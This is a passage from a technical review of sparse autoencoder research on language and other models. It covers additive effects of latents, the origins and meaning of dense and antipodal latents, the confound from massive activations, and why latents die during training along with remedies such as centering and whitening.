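In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) kept the prompt fixed and studied the effects of latents that were already active. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest latents at one position, removed random subsets of them from the activation, and measured the change in a behaviour, such as how strongly the model favoured the correct verb form. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

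They then fitted a formula that gives each latent a fixed effect and adds the effects up. If removing one latent lowers the score by 1 and removing another lowers it by 2, the formula predicts that removing both will lower it by 3. They fitted it on 256 subsets per prompt and tested it on 128 others. Across three models and six behaviours, the formula left a median of only 1.5% to 8% of the variation unexplained.

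Part of this success could come from the later layers responding almost linearly, in which case any set of directions would have additive effects. To check, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into arbitrary mixtures of one another that had the same total and spanned the same subspace. The original latents had less unexplained variation than the mixtures in all 18 cases, though the gap varied. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the unexplained variation was 2% for the latents and 12% for the mixtures, whereas for a number-comparison task in the same model the two were nearly equal.

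Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predictions in all 18 cases. The improvement was small because the simple sum already ranked the held-out subsets almost perfectly. The average rank correlation was 0.978 for the simple sum and 0.996 with the pair terms. Interactions mattered more in early layers, which have more computation after them. For fact recall in Mistral 7B, the unexplained share was 27% at layer 8 and 6% at layer 24.

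Steering, which adds latents' directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour, was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%. The directions act at different layers, so an early one changes the activations that a later one is added to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that another reason steering often disappoints is that a mixed latent pushes the model towards several features at once, including combinations that never occur in real text.

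The two studies are compatible because the set of latents that fire can change a lot between similar prompts, even if the latents that fire on each prompt have nearly additive effects. But neither result identifies merged latents. The experiments by Ma and colleagues keep or remove each latent whole, so a latent that stood for both "blue" and "square" could still have effects that are nearly additive with those of other latents.

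### When the network computes the combination itself

The best defence of composed latents is that a network may itself represent the combination. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, so a network that connects Einstein with relativity must represent something more specific than those three attributes. A latent for Einstein would then be faithful to the network even if most of its direction consisted of shared attributes. But if a network handles colour and shape separately throughout, a latent for "blue square" describes a combination that occurs in the data but that the network does not represent.

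To tell these cases apart, write the direction of the suspected composed latent as

$$d = \alpha\, a + \beta\, b + r,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the directions of the simpler features and $r$ is whatever they don't account for. One experiment would remove only $r$ from the activation and leave $a$ and $b$ in place. If the model then forgot relativity but still treated Einstein as a German scientist, $r$ would carry information about the combination. Removing other components of the same size would provide a control. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained gives such experiments plenty to work with.

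The combination could matter even if $r$ is zero. A neuron in a later layer might add up $a$ and $b$ and fire only when the total exceeds 1.5. With both features at strength 1 it outputs 0.5, and with either one alone it outputs nothing. Replacing the composed latent with separate latents for $a$ and $b$ would not reveal this, because the activation would be exactly the same. The researcher has to remove the parts one at a time and compare four outputs:

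$$I = y_{ab} - y_a - y_b + y_0.$$

Here $y_{ab}$ is the output with both parts present, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the outputs with only one, and $y_0$ is the output with neither. $I$ is zero if the effects add, and it is 0.5 for the neuron above. The pairwise terms that Ma and colleagues fitted measure $I$ between whole latents, and the same method would work on the parts of a single latent.

$I$ would have to be larger for $a$ and $b$ than for other pairs of features that occur together equally often but have no joint latent. A nonzero $I$ would not be enough, since they found interactions between ordinary latents in every case they tried. Even a larger $I$ would show only that a *later* layer combines the two features. Separate latents for $a$ and $b$ would still describe the layer under study correctly.

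If removing $r$ has no specific effect and the interaction is no larger than usual, the composed latent is probably an artifact of the objective. But this conclusion depends on having the right $a$ and $b$. In practice these would come from a smaller SAE or a meta-SAE, whose own directions may be mixed.

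## Dense latents in language models

Common sparsity terms do little to stop a latent from firing on a large share of tokens, so an SAE can learn dense latents when they reduce reconstruction error. These latents may or may not match something the language model computes. Most of the evidence comes from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

### How common they are

The JumpReLU paper found fewer than 80 dense latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, and almost none in its sparsest SAEs. Figures from Sun and colleagues imply about 100 dense latents, or 0.6%, in an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. That share is at least ten times as high, but the absolute numbers are similar. This is consistent with the number of dense latents depending more on the activations than on the SAE's width, but the evidence is weak because the models and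 layers differ.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) applies a much stricter cutoff, firing on over 90% of inputs, to a large collection of SAEs. Typically 0.02–0.04% of latents met it, which would be three to seven latents in an SAE with 16,384. The highest share was 10%, in a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model. In a typical ReLU, Gated or JumpReLU SAE, the most frequently active latent fired on at least 99% of inputs, compared with about 60% in a typical TopK SAE. Latents that are almost always on may have a different cause from other dense latents, namely an offset that all activations share.

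A high L0 makes dense latents much more common. Gao and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small by averaging the firing frequency of the 768 densest latents, a number chosen to match the dimension of the activations. At $k = 512$, these latents were very dense, removing a single latent affected many of the model's next-token scores instead of just a few, and the latents were noticeably harder to interpret. The result at $k = 256$ is less clear because Gao and colleagues' intermediate example had only 2,048 latents. The average latent therefore had to fire on 12.5% of tokens, whatever it represented. With 32,768 latents, the average would be under 1%, and dense latents would need another explanation.

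Dense latents attracted suspicion partly because they are hard to interpret. The research group EleutherAI had a language model write explanations for over 7,000 latents and tested how well each explanation predicted where its latent fired. Latents whose explanations predicted poorly fired more often, whether or not a similar latent appeared in a second training run.

### Removing the dense subspace

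Sun and colleagues provide the main evidence that dense latents are more than a by-product of training. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the dense subspace and retrained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, the SAE retrained without that subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports the same result, with no new dense latents after the removal.

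More training doesn't get rid of dense latents either. Their number settled within about 100,000 steps and then stayed flat.

These results are evidence against the idea that TopK training produces a set number of dense latents regardless of the data. They are weaker evidence against the idea that an SAE assigns dense latents to whichever directions vary most, since removing the dense subspace would remove those directions too. The control matches the number of latents but not the variance removed. Most dense latents come in opposite pairs, so 100 of them span not much more than 50 dimensions, while 100 ordinary latents can span close to 100. The control therefore probably removed more dimensions but less variance. A fairer control would remove a subspace with equal variance and no dense latents, if the activations contain one.

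Other measurements suggest that variance only partly explains dense latents. A companion workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, describes dense latents as aligned with the principal directions of variance. In the fuller study, Sun and colleagues found that one pair of latents captured most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents had little of their length in the top five components.

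The dense subspace also persists from layer to layer. Sun and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer and measured the angles between the subspaces of latents that fire on over 20% of tokens. The subspaces were similar within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, then changed sharply in the last few layers. The subspaces of random sets of 100 non-dense latents from different layers were nearly at right angles. This comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because two small random samples would rarely include the same feature even if every sparse feature persisted. Still, the SAEs learned much the same dense subspace at neighbouring layers, which would be unlikely if each SAE's training had produced an arbitrary one.

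### Opposite pairs

To measure pairing, Sun and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score. With $e_i$ for the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder direction, the score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

If a latent has a partner with a cosine similarity of −0.96 in the encoder and −0.98 in the decoder, the score is 0.94. Two nearly identical latents would score just as high, but Sun and colleagues checked the similarities separately and found that scores approached 1 only for opposite latents. The score rose strongly with firing frequency. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on over 30% of tokens. The trend held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and for a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small.

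An antipodal pair incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than one always-on latent when activations vary in both directions along a line. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, for data on a single line with an L1 penalty, an optimal solution needs at most two latents, even if a small cluster of tokens has extreme values.

Dorrell also derives when one latent is enough. If the penalty is weak, the best zero point is the median of the data, because the median minimizes the average distance to the values. Suppose a quantity is absent on 70% of tokens and positive on the rest. The median is zero, so a single latent represents the quantity and fires when it is present. If the quantity is absent on only 30% of tokens, the median is positive, and the best solution is a pair of latents, one for values above the median and one for values below it. The second latent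 fires most strongly when the quantity is absent.

An antipodal pair is therefore not evidence that the network's own variable has two signs, and either latent can fire without a feature being present. This may be why Gao and colleagues found that the less dense latent of a pair always looked uninterpretable. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* observes that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, which also fits the theory, since the bias has to set the switching point along every dense direction. But the theory assumes an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty, so it applies only indirectly to TopK and JumpReLU. It also limits each latent of a pair to firing on about half of all tokens, so it doesn't explain latents that fire on 99%.

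An SAE needs two latents to represent both ends of an axis only because strengths can't be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduces an SAE that keeps the $k$ strengths with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, and gives an example of one latent that represents both ends. It reports better reconstruction than TopK on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that TopK reconstructs better on Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results. Signed latents are a natural way to describe a dense direction, but it isn't clear that they suit the rest of the dictionary.

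### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then looked for the meaning of dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They used the SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B and defined six classes, each with an automatic test:

| Class | What the latents seem to track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
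| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | When steering changes the topic, it does so in the intended direction over 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | Quantities with little direct effect on which token comes next | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the output scores least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same letter |
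| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word type predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

**Position.** Sun and colleagues used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured each activation's component along the latent's direction, whether or not the latent fired. Latents for position in the sentence or paragraph appeared mostly before layer 10, and those for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. But one paragraph latent was unaffected by artificially inserted line breaks, so it tracked more than the newline character. It also makes sense that a network would need this information at every token, since the length of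 the sentence so far, for example, helps predict a full stop.

Results from GPT-2 small come close to an independent replication. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in SAEs they had trained in different ways on layer 8. The top two were always the same, and they look like two ends of one axis. One fired more strongly later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, while the other fired more strongly earlier and was active on about 35%.

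The third densest latent, active on about 30% of tokens, is a more doubtful case. It always fired at the first position, with a strength of about 14.7, and much more weakly at many later positions. Gao and colleagues found no pattern in the weak firings and suspect that they are interference. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so first positions make up only 1.6% of tokens and about 5% of this latent's firings. If the weak firings are interference, the latent represents something real but rare, and only its density is an artifact.

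**Context-binding.** Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long stretches of text. Within a pair of these latents, the active one often changes when the topic does. In one text, one latent of a pair in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino and the other fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering. They had Gemma 2 2B continue a text of at least 400 tokens three times, once without steering, once steered towards one latent and once steered towards its partner. To steer, they removed the pair's component from the last token's activation and added the chosen direction at twice its earlier strength in the text. They then used another language model to classify each continuation as closer to the passages where one latent had fired or to those where its partner had. When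 steering changed this classification, the change was in the intended direction about 80% of the time for the best pairs, compared with about half expected by chance. They considered only pairs with at least 40 changes, so luck would rarely produce such a score.

They then replaced the comparison passages with passages from other texts where the same latents had fired. The share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. They interpret this as a sign that the directions are registers that hold the current topic and have no fixed meaning. They acknowledge that each direction could instead represent an abstract feature that nobody has managed to describe. The rise is also hard to assess without a control, such as the same test on latents with a fixed meaning. Passages for a French-text latent should remain comparable across contexts, whereas a continuation about healthcare will seldom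 resemble passages about a casino. The control would show how much of the rise is specific to context-binding pairs.

**Nullspace.** A language model's last step multiplies the activation by an unembedding matrix to score every possible next token. Some directions hardly affect these scores even though activations are large along them. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed the test for the nullspace class, but three quarters of those were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

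Such a direction can still affect the output through normalization, which rescales the activation to a standard size before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the activation that determines the scores has length 10. If the network adds a component of length 10 in a direction that doesn't directly affect the scores, the total length becomes 14.1, and after normalization the first part is only 71% as large as it would have been otherwise. A gap of 4 between the top two scores becomes 2.8, and the odds between those tokens fall from 55:1 to 17:1. The model is then less confident, which means its output has higher entropy.

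Sun and colleagues tested for this mechanism by fixing the activation's component along a latent's direction at a constant value, so that it carried no information. For some nullspace latents, this changed the entropy much more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents, and one had a particularly large effect. The combined activity of that latent and its partner correlated strongly with the model's entropy. Removing the pair's information lowered entropy, but by much less when they froze the normalization factor at its original value. This is the best evidence for any of the six classes, because it identifies both an effect on the output and how that effect occurs. It covers only part of the class, since other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy.

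**Alphabet.** At layer 25, 114 latents promoted or suppressed tokens with a particular first letter, and 21 of them were dense. One latent fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens began with R. Others were more specific, and one for tokens that begin with "br" fired on only 0.6% of tokens. In this class, dense and sparse latents seem to have the same function, and a latent's density depends largely on how common its letters are. The test uses only the latent's effect on the output scores, so it doesn't establish that the latent fires at the right times.

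In early layers, many dense latents fired mainly on meaningful words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and this grouping predicted their firing with a score of about 0.8. Sun and colleagues adopted the grouping after most individual parts of speech had predicted firing less well. A category chosen after seeing such results tends to fit better than one chosen in advance, so the score somewhat overstates how well the grouping predicts firing.

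The pair of latents along the first principal component appeared in SAEs of different widths and L0s, but Sun and colleagues could not readily say what it represented. Classifying latents this way therefore identifies what they reconstruct, but not their function.

### A real subspace with arbitrary latents

The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. For the rest, the evidence that they reflect real structure comes mainly from the remove-and-retrain experiment, which tests the subspace as a whole. A network could have a real dense subspace even if no individual latent in it were a feature.

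Suppose a network represents two unrelated quantities, $a$ and $b$, along perpendicular directions, and both follow the same normal distribution. An SAE could learn one antipodal pair for $a$ and another for $b$, or it could learn pairs for $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction error and average sparsity penalty would be the same, and removing the subspace would eliminate the dense latents in either case. With other distributions, the loss may be lower for the wrong pairs, as it was when Anders and colleagues' activations filled a square and the L1 penalty was lower along the diagonals.

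Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the network's own directions. Their position latents could be an example, because the latents for sentences and for paragraphs are hard to tell apart and may each combine the two signals. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* provides more direct evidence, reporting that a change in the random starting weights changed the individual latents but not the dense subspace. The few densest latents may be an exception, because Gao and colleagues found the same ones in every SAE they examined.

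Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern of stable subspaces and unstable latents in GPT-2, but among rare latents. Their unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so their study parallels the work on dense latents but does not replicate it. They also planted features in a low-dimensional subspace of synthetic data, and the SAEs recovered the subspace but not the features. A subspace can therefore contain definite features even when each training run divides it differently.

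Sun and colleagues also allow that some dense latents may be noisy aggregates of sparse features. For example, if 200 independent features each occurred on 0.1% of tokens and their directions shared a common component, a latent along that component would fire on about 18% of tokens. If a researcher removed the component from the activations and retrained the autoencoder, the dense latent would not return, even though the network never had a dense feature. The remove-and-retrain experiment therefore can't distinguish this case from a true dense feature.

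The uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to remove dense latents through training. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes a penalty to do this, but a commenter objected that dense latents might be basis directions of a dense subspace. In that case, splitting them into rarer latents could make the SAE look more interpretable while moving it further from the network's features. The team behind the penalty replied that this was "pretty plausible".

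### When one direction dominates the activations

The most serious challenge from 2026 concerns massive activations, which are enormous values that some tokens, often the first in a text, have in a few dimensions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put nearly all the variance along the first principal component. In the middle layers of ten language models, that component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

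Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs from several seeds and ranked the latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In five models where one direction dominated, including GPT-2, only 5–11% of the top 50 latents reappeared in another run, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

The direction is well defined, but an SAE can build it in many ways. It can use one latent that points along the component, or several that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, as long as the other parts cancel. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned latents tiles. Suppose two tiles each have a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the component, and their remaining parts point in opposite directions. To produce a component of strength 10, each tile must fire at about 16. Removing one tile makes the reconstruction lose 5 along the component and gain an unwanted 15 in another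 direction.

This seems to happen in practice. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent outside the first principal component, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. Most of the damage therefore came from upsetting the balance between latents. An SAE latent can thus have a large causal effect without representing anything in the network. The entropy experiment avoids this problem because Sun and colleagues edited the model's activation along a single line instead of deleting a latent from a reconstruction.

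The choice of tiles depends on the training objective. Tiles need larger strengths than a single aligned latent does, and TopK doesn't penalize large strengths. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared across runs rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or error. The number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to 1,307, but they were now much the same across runs. In another experiment, they kept the original objective and started one latent along the component. The typical number of tiles fell from 65 to one, but reconstruction was worse than with the arbitrary tiles, as the unexplained share of the remaining variance rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

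Tiles are not necessarily dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fire almost exclusively on the marker that begins each text. The study therefore doesn't refute the claim that dense latents reflect a real subspace, but it gives a measured example of a real direction that each SAE divides arbitrarily.

The six classes may also not generalize to every model, because Sun and colleagues built their taxonomy on Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models in which Delisle and Tan found the problem to be mildest. The first principal component there holds only 78% of the variance, and 87% of the top 50 latents reappear across runs. Delisle and Tan found exactly two latents that align closely with the component, and both recur in every run. These two latents are probably the antipodal pair that Sun and colleagues had found in Gemma Scope. In GPT-2 the component holds 97% of the variance, so the same tests might identify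 far fewer dense latents with a stable meaning.

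## Dead latents across models

Unlike a merged or dense latent, a dead latent can't lower the training loss, because it adds nothing to the reconstruction or the sparsity penalty. Staying off is optimal only for a latent that has nothing worth representing, as with the spare latents in *Broken Latents*. This can also happen under a strong L1 penalty, where shrinkage makes it best for a latent to stay off if its feature never exceeds $\lambda/2$.

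These cases don't explain why SAEs on large networks can lose most of their latents. Gao and colleagues found that having many dead latents makes reconstruction substantially worse, so the loss would be lower if those latents were in use. Most dead latents therefore result from a failure to minimize the objective rather than from the objective itself.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. If a latent's strength is zero on every input, a small change to its decoder direction doesn't alter any reconstruction. Neither does a small change to its encoder direction, because the latent stays below its threshold. Both gradients are zero, however useful the latent would be if it fired, so only changes elsewhere in the SAE can revive it.

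Early remedies tried to revive dead latents during training. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced at Anthropic in 2024, compute a separate reconstruction from the dead latents and use its error to train them. Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

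Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it. They combined AuxK with an encoder that starts as a copy of the decoder, so that each latent initially fires on the direction it writes. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead.

These methods treat dead latents as a training problem, but how often latents die depends heavily on the model being studied. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models. They could avoid dead latents in every language model, but in many of the protein and vision models most latents died even at the best settings. Even within one model, the protein model ESM3, over 80% of latents died in early layers and under 20% in later ones with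 the same SAE settings.

### How a constant offset decides which latents fire

Many latents in the worst-affected layers are dead before training begins. In these layers, a few dimensions of the activation vector have a large value that barely changes from token to token. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector and $w_i$ the encoder direction of latent $i$. The biases start at zero, so the latent's pre-activation is

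$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every input, while the signal depends on what the input contains. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension has a shift of +10 and a signal with a standard deviation of about 1, so it fires on practically every input. With a weight of −0.01, the shift is −10 and the latent practically never fires.

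Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Encoder directions start out random, so a latent's shift is a random draw that is typically $\gamma$ times as large as its signal. If the example above has 1,000 dimensions, $\gamma$ is about 32.

A latent can be dead at the start for two reasons. It is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that no input lifts the pre-activation above zero. It is dead by TopK if it never ranks among the $k$ largest, even though its pre-activation may be positive. If signals follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100,000 signals is about $C = 4.26$ standard deviations. A latent is then dead by ReLU if its shift is below $-C$ standard deviations of the signal, which gives

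$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The formula for TopK replaces zero with a higher bar. When $\gamma$ is large, shifts dominate the ranking, so the bar is roughly the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed:

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

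With 8,192 latents, $k = 64$ and $\gamma = 8$ (about the value in layer 24 of ESM3), $C/\gamma$ is 0.53 and $t_k$ is 2.42. The formulas give $\Phi(-0.53) \approx 30\%$ of latents dead by ReLU and $\Phi(1.89) \approx 97\%$ dead by TopK. The 97% includes the 30%, since a latent that never gets above zero can't exceed the higher TopK threshold either. Only about 240 latents are alive when training starts.

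Doubling the SAE's width to 16,384 latents with the same $k$ of 64 does little to increase the number of live latents. The formula predicts about 270, because the activation needed to rank in the top 64 rises with the number of latents.

### Always-on latents from the same offset

Shifts are as likely to be positive as negative. With a plain ReLU and $\gamma = 8$, about 30% of latents start with a shift so negative that they never fire, and another 30% start with one so positive that they always fire. The remaining 40% fire on some inputs but not others. In the TopK example, roughly 13 latents have shifts large enough to put them in the top $k$ on all 100,000 inputs.

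The live latents that align with the mean soon learn to reconstruct it, although the decoder bias could do this without any latent firing. This may explain some of the latents that are almost always on, which the theory of antipodal pairs doesn't cover. A constant offset can't by itself explain dense latents whose strength varies with the text, such as those for position in a sentence.

### How well the formula predicts death

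On synthetic data where Simon and colleagues set $\gamma$ directly, the death rate at initialization rose steadily with $\gamma$. Changing the mean gave the same curves as changing the spread, as expected if only their ratio matters. On real activations from 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The formulas have no parameters fitted to the death rates.

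The 454 combinations come from only 19 models, so they are not independent tests, although the relationship also holds within model families. The result depends on rescaling every token's activation to a standard size before computing $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61. The rescaling is reasonable because multiplying a token's activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents rank highest on it.

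The formula predicts too many deaths when signals have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations. Setting $C$ to 8 in the worked example lowers the predicted death rates from 30% to 16% for ReLU and from 97% to 92% for TopK. A latent that would otherwise count as dead can stay technically alive because of a rare, extreme input.

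### Slow recovery through the bias

The SAE subtracts its decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from every input, so the shift would disappear if the bias learned the mean. Simon and colleagues tracked dead latents over up to 2 million steps of training on synthetic data to see how close it comes to removing the shift.

Latents that were dead only because of TopK recovered within about 200,000 steps at $\gamma = 20$. The latents that TopK selected first grew strong enough to reconstruct the mean and then weakened, which lowered the activation the others needed to enter the top k. Latents that were dead because of ReLU recovered much more slowly, and only because the bias moved. With the bias frozen, none of them recovered. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, the bias had covered only 50–70% of the distance to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of all latents were still dead.

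The bias is slow partly because the live latents learn the mean first. Encoder gradients grow with the size of the input, but the bias's gradient doesn't. Once the latents reconstruct the mean, little error remains to move the bias. With all latents frozen at $\gamma = 20$, the bias covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had covered only 87% after a million steps.

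The absolute size of the mean also affects how many latents stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, close to what the formula gives. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, against 83% in ESM3. Common optimizers such as Adam move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a rate of 0.001, 100,000 steps can shift each entry of the bias by only about 100.

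AuxK doesn't remove this bottleneck. It applies the ReLU before using the dead latents, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient, and the bias learns no faster. AuxK helps by preventing new deaths. When the strongest latents weaken, the pre-activations of some others fall below zero, and those latents become dead by ReLU. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths cancel about half of the recoveries. AuxK largely prevents them at moderate values of $\gamma$, but not at 30, where most of the latents that are dead by ReLU had been dead that way from the start.

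### Starting the bias at the mean

If the offset causes the deaths, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues tested this with mean-centering, which sets the decoder bias to the centre of the activations before training. The share of latents dead at the start fell from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. By the end of training on layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead with no remedy, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with mean-centering.

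Centering changes the starting value of one set of weights but not the network or the training loss. So these dead latents come from a bad starting point combined with the offset, which is a real property of the network's activations. The loss doesn't reward them, and they aren't evidence that the network has few features.

Researchers already used centering, but inconsistently. Bricken and colleagues initialized the bias at the mean, and later SAEs from Anthropic dropped the step. Gao and colleagues also centered their activations, so AuxK may not be the only reason for their low death rate.

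The choice of center can greatly affect how many latents are dead at the start of training. A few tokens with enormous activations can pull the mean far from where most activations lie. In layer 16 of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents started dead without centering, 89% with the bias set to the mean, and none with the bias set to the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations.

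Centering also reduces dead latents in other SAE designs, but sometimes the SAE becomes much less sparse than intended. On the vision model DINOv2-L, centering reduced the share of dead latents in a JumpReLU SAE from 63% to zero. On AlphaFold3 and the genomic model Evo1, the share also fell to zero, but L0 rose above 640, against a target of 64. An SAE can easily have few dead latents if it isn't sparse, so the share of dead latents is hard to interpret without L0.

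### When activations vary in only a few directions

In the TopK experiments, Evo1 was the only model where centering failed at the middle layer that Simon and colleagues chose for training. Centering reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead at the end. Four of the layer's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of its variance.

TopK causes all the remaining deaths. A latent that points partly along one of the four main directions often ranks near the top because its pre-activations vary widely, while a latent that points elsewhere rarely does because its pre-activations are close to zero. Some latents whose pre-activations vary moderately also die, because they follow the same signal as a stronger latent and peak on the same inputs, where the stronger latent always ranks higher.

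Whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that every principal component has the same variance, left no latents dead at the start of training in any model. This included the first layers of ESM3, ESM2-3B, DINOv3-7B and ProGen2-base, where centering alone left 21–26% dead. For Evo1, partly evening out the variances was enough.

Unlike centering, whitening changes the training objective. If one direction originally had 1,000 times the variance of another, the loss now gives the same relative error in each equal weight. The revived latents could represent faint but real features, or they could fit noise. The death rates under whitening come from untrained SAEs, so they can't show which. For Evo1, dead latents may partly reflect real structure, since a layer that varies mostly in four directions may not have enough features to occupy 8,192 latents.

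### Latents that die during training

Gao and colleagues reported that some latents stop firing during training, and that larger SAEs have more of them. An offset that kills latents at the start can't fully explain this. Sparsity pressure is another cause, which Simon and colleagues isolated using ReLU SAEs on layer 37 of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. After centering, no latents were dead from the offset at the start, but about 80% died during training with an L1 weight of 0.1.

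An L1 penalty lowers a latent's activation every time it fires, and the reconstruction error counteracts this only if the latent is useful, which few are early in training. Once a latent's pre-activation is below zero on every input, neither term gives it a gradient, so it can't recover. Ghost gradients helped somewhat with these deaths but not with deaths caused by an offset.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of the same pressure in SynthSAEBench. The number of dead latents rose when they set L0 to 15, less than half the true L0. This happened in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, even though both used an auxiliary loss. An offset is an unlikely cause, because a rough estimate from the benchmark's settings puts $\gamma$ well below 1. Most of these latents still fired, but so rarely that they counted as dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that the SAEs had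 settled into poor local minima.

The auxiliary loss caused part of the dead-latent problem in Matryoshka SAEs. The standard version trains every dead latent on the error of the full SAE, but the first 128 latents must reconstruct the input without the others, which leaves a much larger error. Giving each group of latents its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. L1 SAEs had no trouble with dead latents when the penalty increased gradually, which suggests that a strong sparsity penalty is most harmful early in training.

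Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents, yet they recovered the planted features poorly, so keeping every latent alive doesn't make a dictionary correct.

The most recent evidence comes from medical search. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK SAEs on embeddings, which are single vectors that summarize a whole query or passage. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the roughly 245,000 texts in the training corpus and none of the training queries. Without AuxK, the share of dead latents fell steeply as $k$ rose:

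| Embedding model | Latents | $k$ | $k$ as a share of latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,216 | 64 | 0.7% | 29% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 128 | 1.4% | 14% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 64 | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 256 | 2.8% | 4% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 256 | 8.3% | 1.0% |

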